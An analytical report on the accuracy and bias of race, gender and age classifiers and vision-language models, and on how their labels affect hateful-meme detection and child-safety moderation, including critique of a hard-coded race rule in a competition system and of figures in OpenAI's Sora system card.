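Microsoft's classifier was the most accurate of the four, but its service was the least useful because its detector missed many faces. The detector missed more men than women in every race group, and missed 26% of Black men but only 11% of Southeast Asian women. Among the faces it detected, the service classified 98.2% of men and 96.9% of women correctly. When missed faces count as errors, the gender gap reverses, and the figures fall to 78.2% for men and 83.0% for women.

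The relevant pair of figures depends on what a moderation pipeline does when it finds no face. The first pair describes the labels the pipeline will use if it sends the picture to a person, while the second applies if it treats the picture as containing nobody.

The detection results have two limits. Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that they didn't test pictures without faces, so a service could have scored well by reporting a face in every picture. They had also used a detector to find the faces when they collected the FairFace dataset, so the test left out any face that detector missed.

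The FairFace model scored 98.0% on the same pictures, with a disparity of 0.013, but they came from its own dataset, so Kärkkäinen and Joo include the result only as an upper bound. The model's mean accuracy on outside photographs was 3.6 percentage points lower, though some of that difference may come from children, who appeared in those photographs but not in the commercial test.

The results also raise doubts about how far the vendors' improvements carried over to other pictures. If the highest error rate in the first audit was 34.7% and the smallest improvement was 17.7 points, then the three named companies' error rates on darker-skinned women in the portraits had fallen to at most 17%. Yet on the FairFace pictures, IBM mislabelled 24% of the Black women it found and Face++ mislabelled 19%. Amazon's error rate was lower on the FairFace pictures, at 10% for Black women, compared with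 31% for darker-skinned women in the portraits.

"Black" and "darker-skinned" don't cover the same people, and any of the companies may have changed its software between the two tests. Still, Amazon ranked behind all three named companies on one set of pictures and ahead of two of them on the other. A buyer who relied on one benchmark would have ranked the companies wrongly for the other kind of picture.

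### The FairFace model in 2026

The FairFace model has scored higher in more recent tests than in the original ones, mostly because the newer tests are easier. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that the model correctly labelled gender for 97% of the faces in the Chicago Face Database and race for 90%. On FACES, a set of photographs of younger, middle-aged and older adults, it correctly labelled the age group of 86%. Both sets contain portraits made for psychology research, which are far cleaner than most photos that users upload.

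The age groups were also broad, such as 20–39 and 40–59. With the original nine age groups, the model correctly classified only about 60% of the FairFace dataset. FACES contains no children or teenagers, and average accuracy fell to 73% when the researchers added two datasets that include them. When the model was wrong, it usually chose the neighbouring age group, which matters little in a survey but is serious when it confuses a teenager with an adult.

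The race accuracy figure also depends on the categories used. The model was weak on Latino and Indian faces, so the researchers merged both groups with Middle Eastern faces into "Others", leaving White, Black, Asian and Others. Labelling a Latino man as Indian then counts as correct, so merging raises the score without changing the model's predictions.

They defend merging these groups by arguing that nobody could tell them apart from a picture. They asked 19 people to each judge the race of 300 generated faces. The volunteers chose the intended label for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. But they called Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and called Latino faces Middle Eastern about as often as Latino. This fits the FairFace model's poor results on Latino faces.

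But the answer counted as correct was the race the researchers had asked the image generator to draw. They note that some generators drew Indian faces that looked Latino, so some of the confusion must come from the generators. A second analysis measured how far apart the groups lie in the numbers the FairFace model computes for each face, and found that the three merged groups overlap heavily. The researchers take this as a sign that the difficulty isn't specific to the FairFace model, but the overlap can't show that because the numbers come from that model.

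Generated faces give high scores elsewhere too. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares three tools on 1,832 generated faces, with the requested race and gender as the right answer:

| Tool | Race, four categories | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace model | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 88% | 93% |

The comparison leaves out Latino and Middle Eastern people because of the confusion reported in earlier work. Image generators also tend to draw typical members of a group, so these scores are probably close to the best the tools can do. The scores are more useful for auditing an image generator than for moderating people's everyday photos.

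Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one group, even when the faces are generated. When *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* varied the emotion in the prompt, the FairFace model labelled only 70% of the happy White faces as White, compared with 80% of the disgusted ones.

### Vision-language models

A moderation team may no longer use a dedicated face classifier, because a vision-language model will answer questions about race, gender and age. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four such models with 120 images per group from the two versions of Meta's Casual Conversations dataset. An age estimate counted as correct if it was within five years.

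| Model | Gender, version 1 | Gender, version 2 | Age, version 1 | Age, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.5% | 54.2% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 3n | 98.8% | 94.4% | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 95.9% | 95.0% | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 95.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 42.8% |

Three of the models classify gender correctly almost every time on clear pictures of adults. On version 1, Gemini was right on 99.2% of men and 94.2% of women, but on version 2 it did slightly better on women than on men, so with 120 images per group the gap may be chance. Phi-4's accuracy fell from 95% on one dataset to 48.8%, about the same as random guessing, on a very similar one. That drop can't be chance, and it is a good reason to test on more than one dataset.

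Age errors were large and uneven. On version 1, Gemini estimated age to within five years for 40.2% of people aged 70 and over, and the other three models did so for between 8.3% and 31.7%. On version 2, Gemini was right for 88.3% of people aged 18 to 29 but only 40.0% of those in their thirties.

Elobaid's skin tone test counted an answer as correct if it was within one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. Under this lenient rule, a model can score 50% without telling skin tones apart, because answering "type 3" for everybody counts as correct for types 2, 3 and 4. Qwen did almost exactly this on version 2, giving type 3 for 99.8% of the images and scoring 50.0%. It was marked correct for every person of types 2 to 4 and for nobody else. Gemini scored 87.8%, with its worst result, 62.5%, on the lightest skin.

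Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested nine models on 142 faces from the FairFace dataset itself for each combination of race and gender, and asked the models to choose among the seven race labels. Six of the nine were diffusion models, which fill in all the words of an answer gradually instead of writing them from left to right. The table gives race accuracy for the three best models and the worst, on pictures that included some background.

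| Race label | InternVL2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Dream-VL (diffusion) | MMaDA (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 92% | 87% | 94% | 32% |
| Black | 90% | 87% | 92% | 52% |
| White | 80% | 84% | 79% | 35% |
| Indian | 70% | 76% | 76% | 24% |
| Middle Eastern | 58% | 54% | 48% | 21% |
| Latino | 54% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 42% | 51% | 36% | 0% |
| All | 69% | 68% | 68% | 24% |

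The three better models do poorly on the same groups as the FairFace model. Each correctly labeled the gender of 95% to 99% of both women and men, so their race labels are much less reliable than their gender labels. The disparity formula can't be applied to MMaDA because its score of zero for Southeast Asian faces would require dividing by zero.

Some of the errors on Latino and Southeast Asian faces may be disagreements about ambiguous pictures. Atabuzzaman and Thomas argue that ambiguity can't explain all of them. Their best evidence is a pair of models that differ only in their language model. On closely cropped faces, one labelled 63% of Latino faces East Asian, while the other mostly chose Indian or White. If the labels were at fault, the two models should have made similar errors.

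They balanced the 14 cells but don't report gender accuracy for each race, so their results can't show whether accuracy is still lowest for Black women. CLIP, an older kind of model, does show a gap by race. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) reports that CLIP, after further training on the FairFace dataset, separated women from men with an AUROC of about 0.95 for Black faces and 0.998 for White faces, meaning it misordered about 5% of Black woman–man pairs and 0.2% of White pairs. A training method meant to even out performance across groups brought no clear improvement.

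Most of the models in these tests are small, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so the strongest current models may well do better. How tightly the pictures are cropped will probably still matter. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas cropped them to little more than the face, MMaDA correctly identified the gender of 92% of men but only 69% of women. With more of the surroundings visible, it was right for 94% of both. The looser crop also raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on Latino faces from 21% to 39%, but lowered its accuracy on White faces from 87% to 84%. Developers should test a model on pictures cropped exactly as their pipeline will crop them.

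## Race and gender labels as inputs to hateful-meme detection

A moderation system can pass a face classifier's labels to a second classifier that decides whether a post breaks a rule. Researchers have tried this mostly with hateful memes. A meme is a picture with a short caption laid over it. The caption "love the way you smell today" is friendly over a photograph of roses and insulting over a photograph of a skunk, so software that reads only the caption can't tell the two apart. Race and gender labels are meant to give the second classifier information about who is in the picture, which the caption often leaves out.

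### The Hateful Memes Challenge

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) describes 10,000 memes that Facebook, now Meta, released so that researchers could compare their detectors on the same material. It defines hate speech as an attack on people because of a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Attacks include comparing people to animals, calling them inferior, demanding their exclusion and joking about hate crimes. An insult to a celebrity counts as hate speech only if it concerns one of the listed characteristics, and an attack on a terrorist group doesn't count. The same caption can therefore be hateful or not depending on its target.

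The researchers started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. After discarding duplicates and images that weren't memes, they had 162,000. Annotators cut these to about 46,000 by removing memes that had captions in other languages than English or contained slurs, nudity or other violations. They then rebuilt the memes on similar stock photographs from Getty Images that Facebook could license, and dropped a meme if no photograph preserved its meaning. Other annotators, who had four hours of training on the definition of hatefulness, rated the new memes.

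For each hateful meme, the annotators looked for the smallest change that would make it harmless. With the skunk meme, they could replace the skunk with roses or change the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell". The harmless version is called a benign confounder. Without such memes, a detector could score well by flagging every caption that contains the word "black", whatever the picture showed. In the test set, 40% of memes are hateful only when picture and caption are combined, 10% are hateful in one of them alone (nearly always the caption), 40% are benign confounders and 10% are other harmless memes.

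| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only (better of two) | 52.4% | 0.577 |
| Caption only | 62.8% | 0.690 |
| Best model using both | 69.5% | 0.754 |
| Trained people | 84.7% | – |

Half the test memes are hateful, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Detectors that used only the picture were barely more accurate than that. People did far better, but annotators often disagreed with each other (kappa of 0.68).

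Kiela and colleagues also sorted the hateful memes in their development set (the data used to check a model before the final test) by target. Of these memes, 47.1% attacked race or ethnicity, 39.3% religion and 14.8% gender. The shares add up to more than 100% because one meme can attack several groups.

### Zhu's winning system

Zhu added race labels because race accounts for a large share of the hateful memes. Zhu argued that a few thousand memes are too few for a network to learn to recognise race on its own. Memes also refer to news and celebrities that change by the week. The winning system therefore uses outside tools to get race labels and information about these references before training begins.

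The system first needs a picture without a caption. Aggarwal, Liman and colleagues (2021), who rebuilt the system, describe this step in *VL-BERT+*. Text recognition software finds the caption and blacks it out, and another program fills the gaps with plausible background. Memes made of several pictures are split into separate images.

Google's Web Entity Detection service then returns short text labels for the picture, which Zhu calls entity tags, based on web text about similar images. These may name a person, an event or an object.

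An object detector draws a box around each person. Other software finds every face or head, and the FairFace model labels each one by race and gender. The system then attaches the labels to the box that overlaps the face most. A person whose head is hidden gets no label. When people overlap, the system may attach labels to the wrong person, for instance when an adult holds a child whose face lies inside both boxes.

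The system then passes the labels as extra words to VL-BERT, a network that takes in a sequence of words and image regions, each represented by a list of numbers. Zhu extended VL-BERT so that every tag comes with the numbers for the part of the picture it describes. This links a "male" label to a particular man in a group photograph, just as it links the entity tag "bowler hat" to the region with the hat. The network learns from the training memes how to combine the tags, image regions and caption into a score.

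Zhu's final system averages the scores of VL-BERT and three similar networks, UNITER, VILLA and ERNIE-ViL. UNITER had already learned from ordinary captioned photographs to judge whether a caption matches its picture. Because hateful memes often pair a picture of people with words about something else, Zhu treated "match" as harmless and "mismatch" as hateful before training UNITER on memes. This raised UNITER's AUROC from 0.765 to 0.778 without any information about race or gender.

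The system reached an AUROC of 0.845, compared with about 0.71 when Zhu applied existing multimodal models. The 84.7% for people is an accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the AUROC. A similar detector in *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2021) had an AUROC of 0.828 and an accuracy of 75.8%, so Zhu's system was probably right on slightly more than three memes in four, well short of people.

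### A rule for Black faces

The published code includes a step that Zhu's report omits. After averaging the scores, the script *ensemble.py* sets a test meme's score to 1.0, the maximum, if every face with a race label is labelled Black and the caption contains a word close in meaning to one of ten listed words, which include "crime", "jail", "slave" and "gorilla". The script skips memes in which the object detector found a monkey or in which the main colour in the middle of a face is far from any skin tone.

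The script reads the memes from the competition's final test, so the 0.845 probably includes this rule. Zhu gives no score without it.

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a Black lawyer with the caption "He spent nine years in prison for a crime he didn't commit". The rule gives the post a score of 1.0, however low the four networks scored it, so it would be flagged at any usable threshold. Nothing else in the picture or the caption can outweigh the match. The same caption over a White lawyer's photograph keeps the average of the networks' scores.

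The rule may still have done well in the competition because of how annotators made the benign confounders. If a hateful meme pairs a Black man with a caption about crime, one harmless version keeps the man and changes the caption, and the other keeps the caption and changes the picture. Neither version has both the man and the caption, so the rule usually does not flag them. The test set contains few harmless memes that have both, although newspapers publish pictures of that kind every day.

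Because the FairFace model mislabels some Black faces, the rule would also miss some of the memes it was written for. The rule would also apply to anyone the model wrongly labels as Black.

### How much the labels add

Zhu reports a clear gain for VL-BERT from adding entity, race and gender tags, but the text gives no figure for race and gender tags alone. The comparisons with the other networks cover only entity tags, which noticeably improved ERNIE-ViL but made UNITER worse or barely changed it. Zhu suggests that VL-BERT and ERNIE-ViL are better at linking words to parts of the picture or at representing text. Later papers often cite Zhu as evidence that race and gender tags help, but the written results alone can't establish this.

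Lee and colleagues did test the two separately. They added the same Google tags and the FairFace model's race and gender labels to the caption as text, and trained their detector with each kind of information removed. Their second dataset, MultiOFF, has 743 memes about the 2016 US presidential election.

| Added information | Hateful Memes, AUROC | Hateful Memes, accuracy | MultiOFF, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
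| Neither | 0.703 | 62.0% | 62.0 |
| Race and gender labels only | 0.682 | 60.6% | 62.0 |
| Entity tags only | 0.808 | 72.8% | 60.5 |
| Both | 0.828 | 75.8% | 64.6 |

On the Hateful Memes data, entity tags alone raised the AUROC by 0.105. Race and gender labels alone lowered it by 0.021, but raised it by 0.020 when the detector already had entity tags. A race label may be useful only when the detector also has information about what the meme refers to, or both small changes may be noise. With 500 memes in the test set, an AUROC near 0.8 has a margin of error of almost 0.04. The MultiOFF test set had only 149 memes, so its differences of two to four points are very weak evidence.

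The same researchers reran Zhu's four networks one at a time. VL-BERT, the only one with race and gender labels, scored 0.788. The other three, which had only entity tags, scored between 0.780 and 0.787. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in other ways, but it shows no sign of a large benefit from the labels.

Aggarwal and colleagues used the labels for a harder task, identifying which characteristic a meme attacks: race, religion, sex, nationality or disability. Adding race and gender labels to entity tags raised the overall AUROC from 0.91 to 0.92 and the F1 score from 0.64 to 0.70. They found no statistically significant difference between the version with entity tags alone and their best system, which added race, gender and emotion labels.

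The score for detecting attacks on religion rose more than the scores for race and sex, although the FairFace model has no religion label. It rose from 0.87 to 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.81 for race and 0.86 to 0.87 for sex. The detector may have learned to use "Middle Eastern" as a stand-in for Muslim, which would be wrong for many people labeled that way. Even with all the labels, the best system found only 22 of the 78 memes that attacked a race.

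A third team gave the FairFace model's race, gender and age labels, without entity tags, directly to a transformer, the type of network behind VL-BERT. In *MemeFier*, Koutlis, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2023) report an AUROC of 0.801 with the labels and 0.787 without them, again on 500 memes.

All three teams found a gain of 0.01 to 0.02 when they added race and gender labels to their strongest system. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain all three. The evidence is still weaker than it looks, because researchers tend to drop components that don't help before they publish. The labels probably provide a small real benefit, far smaller than that of entity tags.

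### Detectors without a face classifier

Hazman, McKeever and Griffith (2023), in *Meme Sentiment Analysis Enhanced with Multimodal Spatial Encoding and Face Embedding*, object that Zhu's tags leave out emotion, expression and identity. Their system, which judges whether a meme's mood is positive or negative, replaces the tags with the output of FaceNet, a face-recognition network that turns each face into a list of numbers. The numbers can encode race and gender among other features, but an engineer can't read either from them or correct a mistake.

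Recent detectors mostly use vision-language models, which need no separate face classifier. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025) describes a detector in which a vision-language model writes an interpretation of the meme, and a smaller network uses both the interpretation and the meme to produce the score. If the interpretation mentions that a man in the picture is Black, the network receives that information in a sentence instead of as a label.

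Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, make the vision-language model itself the detector. Identity information enters their system in three ways:

- The model reads race, gender and clothing from the picture for itself.
- Every training meme comes with an annotation that names the target of the attack.
- A program searches Wikipedia for one or two concepts behind each training meme, such as a historical event, and a second program turns the results into short explanations of the caption, the picture and the two together.

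The model first learns to produce these explanations, then learns to answer only "hateful" or "benign", and finally trains again on the memes it was least sure about. During detection it receives the meme and a question, with no target annotation. On the Hateful Memes data, a version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL classified 63.4% of memes correctly before this training, 75.6% after training on the correct answers alone, and 83.5% after all three stages, close to the 84.7% that trained people classified correctly.

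The background knowledge accounts for much of this gain. Learning the explanations before the answers raised accuracy from 75.6% to 81.9%, and the last stage added the rest of the gain. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that knowing what a picture refers to matters more than having a race label for the people in it.

A target annotation also differs from a FairFace label because the FairFace model labels the people in the picture, who may not be the target. For example, a picture of a White politician can carry a caption attacking immigrants. One meme that Lee and colleagues analysed insulted Michelle Obama's appearance but showed no woman, so a face classifier had no useful face to label.

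Vision-language models still infer race from faces, and those in the tests described earlier confused the same groups as the FairFace model did. Because these models take no separate label to remove, testers have to change the person in the picture and compare the scores, as in audits of whole pipelines.

### How a label becomes a shortcut

If a race label was more common among hateful memes than harmless ones in training, it can raise a meme's score even when nothing in the meme is hateful.

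In an invented example, 60% of the training memes with a certain race tag are hateful, compared with 30% of the rest. The caption and picture of a new meme suggest slightly that it is harmless. Such evidence is 0.8 times as common in hateful memes as in harmless ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 0.8. To combine this ratio with the training shares, a detector can convert each share into odds (the hateful share divided by the harmless share), multiply by 0.8 and convert back. Lowering a network's loss during training pushes its scores towards the same result, although the network doesn't carry out these steps explicitly.

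| | Meme with the tag | Meme without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful share in training | 60% | 30% |
| Odds | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.429 |
| Odds × 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.343 |
| Score | 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55 | 0.343 / 1.343 = 0.26 |
| With a threshold of 0.5 | Flagged | Not flagged |

The two memes have equally harmless content, but the system flags one because of who is in it. In this example, the system flags a tagged meme unless its other evidence has a likelihood ratio below 0.67, but flags an untagged meme only if the ratio is above 2.33. A tagged meme therefore needs evidence of harmlessness 3.5 times as strong to avoid being flagged.

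Both scores are correct for memes like those in the training set, where 55% of the tagged memes with such evidence are hateful. The detector produces more false positives on a platform where most pictures of the tagged group are birthday photographs and jokes between friends. Developers may raise the threshold to 0.6 to reduce them. This meme would then not be flagged, but the 3.5-fold gap between the groups would remain.

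If the face classifier wrongly tags the person in the harmless meme as a member of the group, the score rises from 0.26 to 0.55 and the meme is flagged. The user who posted it can't tell why, and neither can a reviewer who sees only the picture, caption and score.

A missing tag causes false negatives. Suppose a hateful meme attacks the group and contains evidence twice as common in hateful memes as in harmless ones. With the tag, its odds are 1.5 × 2 = 3 and its score is 0.75. If the classifier misses the face or picks another race, the odds are 0.429 × 2 = 0.857 and the score is 0.46, so the attack stays up. The tag that causes false positives for the group also helps catch attacks on it, and the group loses that protection whenever the classifier fails.

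The FairFace model misclassifies most Latino faces, so if a hateful-meme detector uses its race labels as input, a Latino user's score could depend mainly on which wrong label the model assigned.

### Whether real memes have the correlation

A classifier can learn to treat race or gender as a sign of hate only if they are correlated with hate in the training memes. The Hateful Memes dataset should be fairly safe from this, because some of its benign confounders are harmless memes that reuse a hateful meme's picture with a new caption. The faces are the same, so any race label on the hateful meme also appears on the harmless one.

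Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, checked this by comparing the challenge data with 2,840 memes from Pinterest, an image-sharing site. They estimated the race of each face with DEX, another face classifier. The table shows the percentage of faces by estimated race in each group of memes.

| Predicted race | Challenge, harmless | Challenge, hateful | Pinterest, harmless | Pinterest, hateful |
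|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42.1% | 41.5% | 48.1% | 60.9% |
| Black | 15.3% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| Latino | 14.5% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| Middle Eastern | 11.2% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 9.5% |
| Asian | 10.8% | 10.6% | 13.9% | 9.7% |
| Indian | 6.1% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 3.2% |

In the challenge data, the racial mix is nearly the same in hateful and harmless memes, so race alone predicts almost nothing. On Pinterest, however, White faces are 1.27 times as common in hateful memes as in harmless ones, and Black faces are 0.59 times as common. A detector trained on the Pinterest memes could learn to treat a Black face as a sign that a meme is harmless, and let racist memes through.

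The way the researchers collected the memes probably explains this. They searched for words such as "sexist" and "offensive" to find hateful memes and "funny" or "wholesome" to find harmless ones. Pinterest blocks searches for racist memes, so many of the memes that attack Black people never reached the sample. The search words also mislabeled some memes. When Kirk and colleagues checked 50 of each kind by hand, 40 of the supposedly hateful ones were hateful and 47 of the supposedly harmless ones were harmless. The sample therefore doesn't represent hate on the internet at large, but it does show how a collection method can create a link between race and hate that a detector then learns.

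Gender is more strongly linked to abuse in a collection of 4,043 Bengali memes, 1,515 of them abusive. Das and Mukherjee (2023), in *BanglaAbuseMeme*, ran the FairFace model on the pictures to analyse the dataset, but didn't use the labels as inputs to their detectors. Women made up 41.5% of the faces in abusive memes and 26.8% of those in the others. They say this may indicate that women are frequent victims of abuse, which is plausible. They describe the share in abusive memes as double, but it is 1.55 times as high.

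With those shares, roughly 48% of memes showing only a woman's face would be abusive, compared with 32% of those showing only a man's. Even though this correlation reflects real abuse, a detector that learned it would give every picture of a woman a higher starting score, and so remove more harmless posts by the people it is supposed to protect.

The FairFace model found no face in 33.2% of the Bengali memes. Some of these presumably show people the detector missed, and others show cartoons, animals or objects. Kirk and colleagues, using FaceNet, found no face in about 28% of the challenge memes and roughly half to three-fifths of the Pinterest ones. Memes without a detected face have no face labels, and a classifier can use the missing label as a shortcut. In the Pinterest sample, 52.0% of hateful memes had a face, compared with 38.8% of harmless ones.

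### False positives that need both halves

Benign confounders stop a detector from relying on the picture alone or the caption alone, but they do little to stop it from using a shortcut that combines the two. Many of the challenge's hateful memes use "dishwasher" as an insult for women. The word is also common in the harmless versions with a new picture, so it can't predict hate by itself, but "dishwasher" together with a picture of a woman still predicts it very well.

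Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, examined VisualBERT and ViLBERT, two networks that received no race or gender labels. They measured how much each word pushed the score towards "hateful" and which parts of the picture the network linked to it. VisualBERT flagged one meme that was labelled harmless. The words "dishwasher" and "sandwich" raised its score, and the network linked both to the woman in the picture. The researchers conclude that VisualBERT had probably learned to treat that combination as hateful in general. In another false positive, about goat meat in Islamic countries, the word "Islamic" raised the score, but the network linked it only weakly to the picture.

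This evidence comes from two memes, and the first is a poor example. Its caption, over a picture of a woman, jokes about ordering a dishwasher and receiving a sandwich maker, which many people would call sexist. The network may have classified it correctly despite its label. Lee and colleagues also considered some memes in the dataset mislabelled, including a joke about Catholic priests marked as harmless.

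Lee and colleagues' own detector, which did receive the FairFace model's labels, made a clearer mistake when it flagged a harmless meme about the proper way to pop a blackhead. They suggest that the word "black" and a picture the detector associated with women misled it. This too is a single case, and it doesn't show that the FairFace labels caused the error, since networks without such labels make similar errors.

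A detector that uses a shortcut like this, flagging posts that pair a group with a stereotyped word or image, does the most harm to people who post about their own group. It could flag a woman who repairs dishwashers and posts a picture of herself at work, or a Muslim cook who shares a goat recipe. Measuring how often detectors flag such posts would require harmless pictures and captions that contain the same pairings, which the makers of the challenge had no reason to collect.

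### Whether a detector needs to know who is pictured

The usual defence of race and gender labels is that hate speech has a target, and a detector that ignores identity can't recognise it. Koutlis and colleagues give this as their reason for adding the labels. The argument is correct as far as the definition of hate speech goes. "Time to go home" may be a call for exclusion over a photograph of a Latino family, but it is a joke over a photograph of tired party guests. Applying a rule against attacks on racial groups to the first meme requires some judgement of race.

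A separate race label is a weak way to supply that judgement, though. In this example, the FairFace model would probably mislabel the family. When the labels do help, they raise AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.02 on a dataset designed to prevent the simplest shortcuts. On memes collected without that precaution, the same labels could produce a similar gain but many more false positives, and AUROC would not show how those false positives were spread across groups.

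Leaving out the FairFace labels doesn't stop a hateful-meme detector from using race and gender as a shortcut. Any network that processes the picture can pick them up from it, as VisualBERT's false positives suggest, and a vision-language model certainly can. Omitting the labels does remove errors from wrong tags, but it also removes the chance to see what the tags contributed.

That last point is the best argument for keeping any race and gender labels explicit. A team can run the detector on each meme with and without the labels and compare the scores. If the meme crosses the threshold only with the labels, as in the invented example with 0.55 and 0.26, the system should send it to a person instead of removing it. Some of these memes will be real attacks that only make sense if the viewer knows who is pictured, and others will be harmless posts by someone from a group that often gets attacked.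 The scores alone can't separate the two. A hard-coded score of 1.0, as in Zhu's script, would remove both kinds without human review.

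## Age and gender classification in nudity and child-safety moderation

Nudity and child-safety systems more often use a single age or gender estimate to choose which rule applies to the rest of the image than hateful-meme detectors do with race. In a hateful-meme detector, a race label is one of many inputs, and the caption can outweigh it.

A hypothetical pipeline might remove pictures of adults that score above 0.8 for sexual content and pictures of minors that score above 0.2. A school portrait that scores 0.1 would stay up and an explicit picture that scores 0.9 would come down, whatever the estimated age. A swimwear photo that scores 0.5 would come down only if the age classifier labeled the person a minor.

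The damage from wrong ages therefore depends on how many pictures score between the two thresholds. If 5% of adults' pictures do, and the classifier mistakes 3% of adults for minors, then about 0.15% of adults' pictures will be removed because of a wrong age. This assumes the two rates are unrelated, which is probably false, since the adults who look under 18 are mostly young, and young adults may post more beach photographs than older adults do.

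The designer also has to choose how sure the classifier must be before the stricter rule applies. Let *p* be the chance that the person is under 18, and let missing a minor be *k* times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult. The stricter rule does less expected harm when

p × k > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 / (1 + k)

A designer who restricts access whenever *p*, the probability that the person is a minor, exceeds 20% is treating a missed minor as only four times as bad as a wrongly restricted adult, which seems much too low for sexual content. If a missed minor is 99 times as bad, the cutoff is 1%. These cutoffs assume that *p* is accurate, and a classifier's score is an accurate probability only if the mix of adults and children in live traffic resembles the mix used to calibrate it.

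### The under-18 classifier in Sora

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) gives unusually complete numbers for a switch of this kind. Sora, released in December 2024, generated videos from written prompts or uploaded pictures. One of its classifiers predicted whether an image showed a person under 18 or whether the text referred to a minor.

OpenAI refused requests to turn an uploaded picture into a video if the classifier found a minor in the picture. If a written prompt referred to a minor, OpenAI applied much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content. Mistaking an adult for a minor in an upload therefore blocked even innocent requests, while the same mistake with a prompt affected only borderline videos.

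OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 images. OpenAI wanted it to flag realistic images of children but not cartoons or sketches of children, which OpenAI allowed if they weren't sexual.

| Images | Number | Flagged as a child | Accuracy from the counts | Accuracy OpenAI printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.37% | 99.28% |
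| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 99.27% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

OpenAI appears to have swapped the accuracy figures for the two adult rows. Anyone who relies on the printed figure will think the classifier wrongly flags 0.7% of real adults, but the rate calculated from the counts is 2.6%.

The classifier's recall was 97.86%. Its precision was 80.95%, with 1,555 of 1,921 flags correct. Drawings of children accounted for 323 of the 366 wrong flags. Precision on the realistic images alone was 97.7%, but 54% of those images showed children. A test set needs many images of children to measure recall, but live uploads contain far fewer, so precision on them would likely be lower.

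In a set of one million realistic images, 2% of them showing children, the classifier would flag 19,572 of the 20,000 children and miss 428. It would also flag 25,752 (2.63%) of the 980,000 adults. Precision would fall to about 43% (19,572 of 45,324 flagged images), so most of the people flagged as children would be adults. The test included only 36 wrongly flagged adults, so the 2.63% is uncertain by about 0.85 percentage points either way, and precision could be anywhere from 37% to 53%.

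The classifier's scores would also be misleading, because children are about 57 times rarer relative to adults in this traffic than in the realistic test images. If the scores were well calibrated on the test, a face with a score of 50% would have only a 1.7% chance of being a child's in this traffic. A designer who picked the 1% cutoff above would have to correct the scores before applying the cutoff.

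### A doubled error rate for one group

OpenAI warned that age prediction models "may systematically underestimate the age of individuals from certain racial groups", but it published no breakdown by race. To illustrate the effect of such a bias, suppose that one group makes up a tenth of both the adults and the children in the million images, and that the classifier wrongly flags its adults twice as often as other adults.

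| | Adults | Adults wrongly flagged | Children correctly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group, at the ordinary rate (2.63%) | 98,000 | 2,575 | 1,957 | 43% |
| The group, at double the rate (5.26%) | 98,000 | 5,150 | 1,957 | 28% |
| Everyone, with the group's rate doubled | 980,000 | 28,327 | 19,572 | 41% |

Adults in this group would have one upload in 19 refused instead of one in 38. Overall precision would fall only from 43% to 41%, which a team watching that figure alone could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The problem would be just as hard to see in OpenAI's test set. If a tenth of its 1,370 realistic adults came from the group, the doubled rate would produce about seven wrong flags instead of four.

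Overestimating the age of children in some group is more dangerous than underestimating it, because the classifier misses more of them and the stricter rule doesn't apply to those it misses. Sora had other protections that didn't depend on the under-18 label. OpenAI compared uploads with known child sexual abuse material, ran a separate classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find new material, and used a third classifier for any sexual content involving minors. It also checked two frames per second of finished video and blocked the whole video if any frame was unsafe. But a classifier that looks for sexual content involving minors also has to judge age, so it may make mistakes on the same faces.

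### OpenAI's current image moderation

A multimodal reasoning model now monitors OpenAI's image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5. It does not have to produce a separate under-18 score like those OpenAI tabulated for Sora.

OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, a forbidden image reached the user for 0.52% of prompts with one version of the new generator, 1.04% with the other, and 2.07% with ChatGPT Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one, two and four images from 193 prompts. OpenAI found no statistically significant improvement in this outcome for any category.

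Every prompt in the test was meant to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often the monitor blocks a harmless picture, such as a 25-year-old's holiday photo. OpenAI also mentions running several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories around minors, but the system card includes no results from them and no error rates by demographic group.

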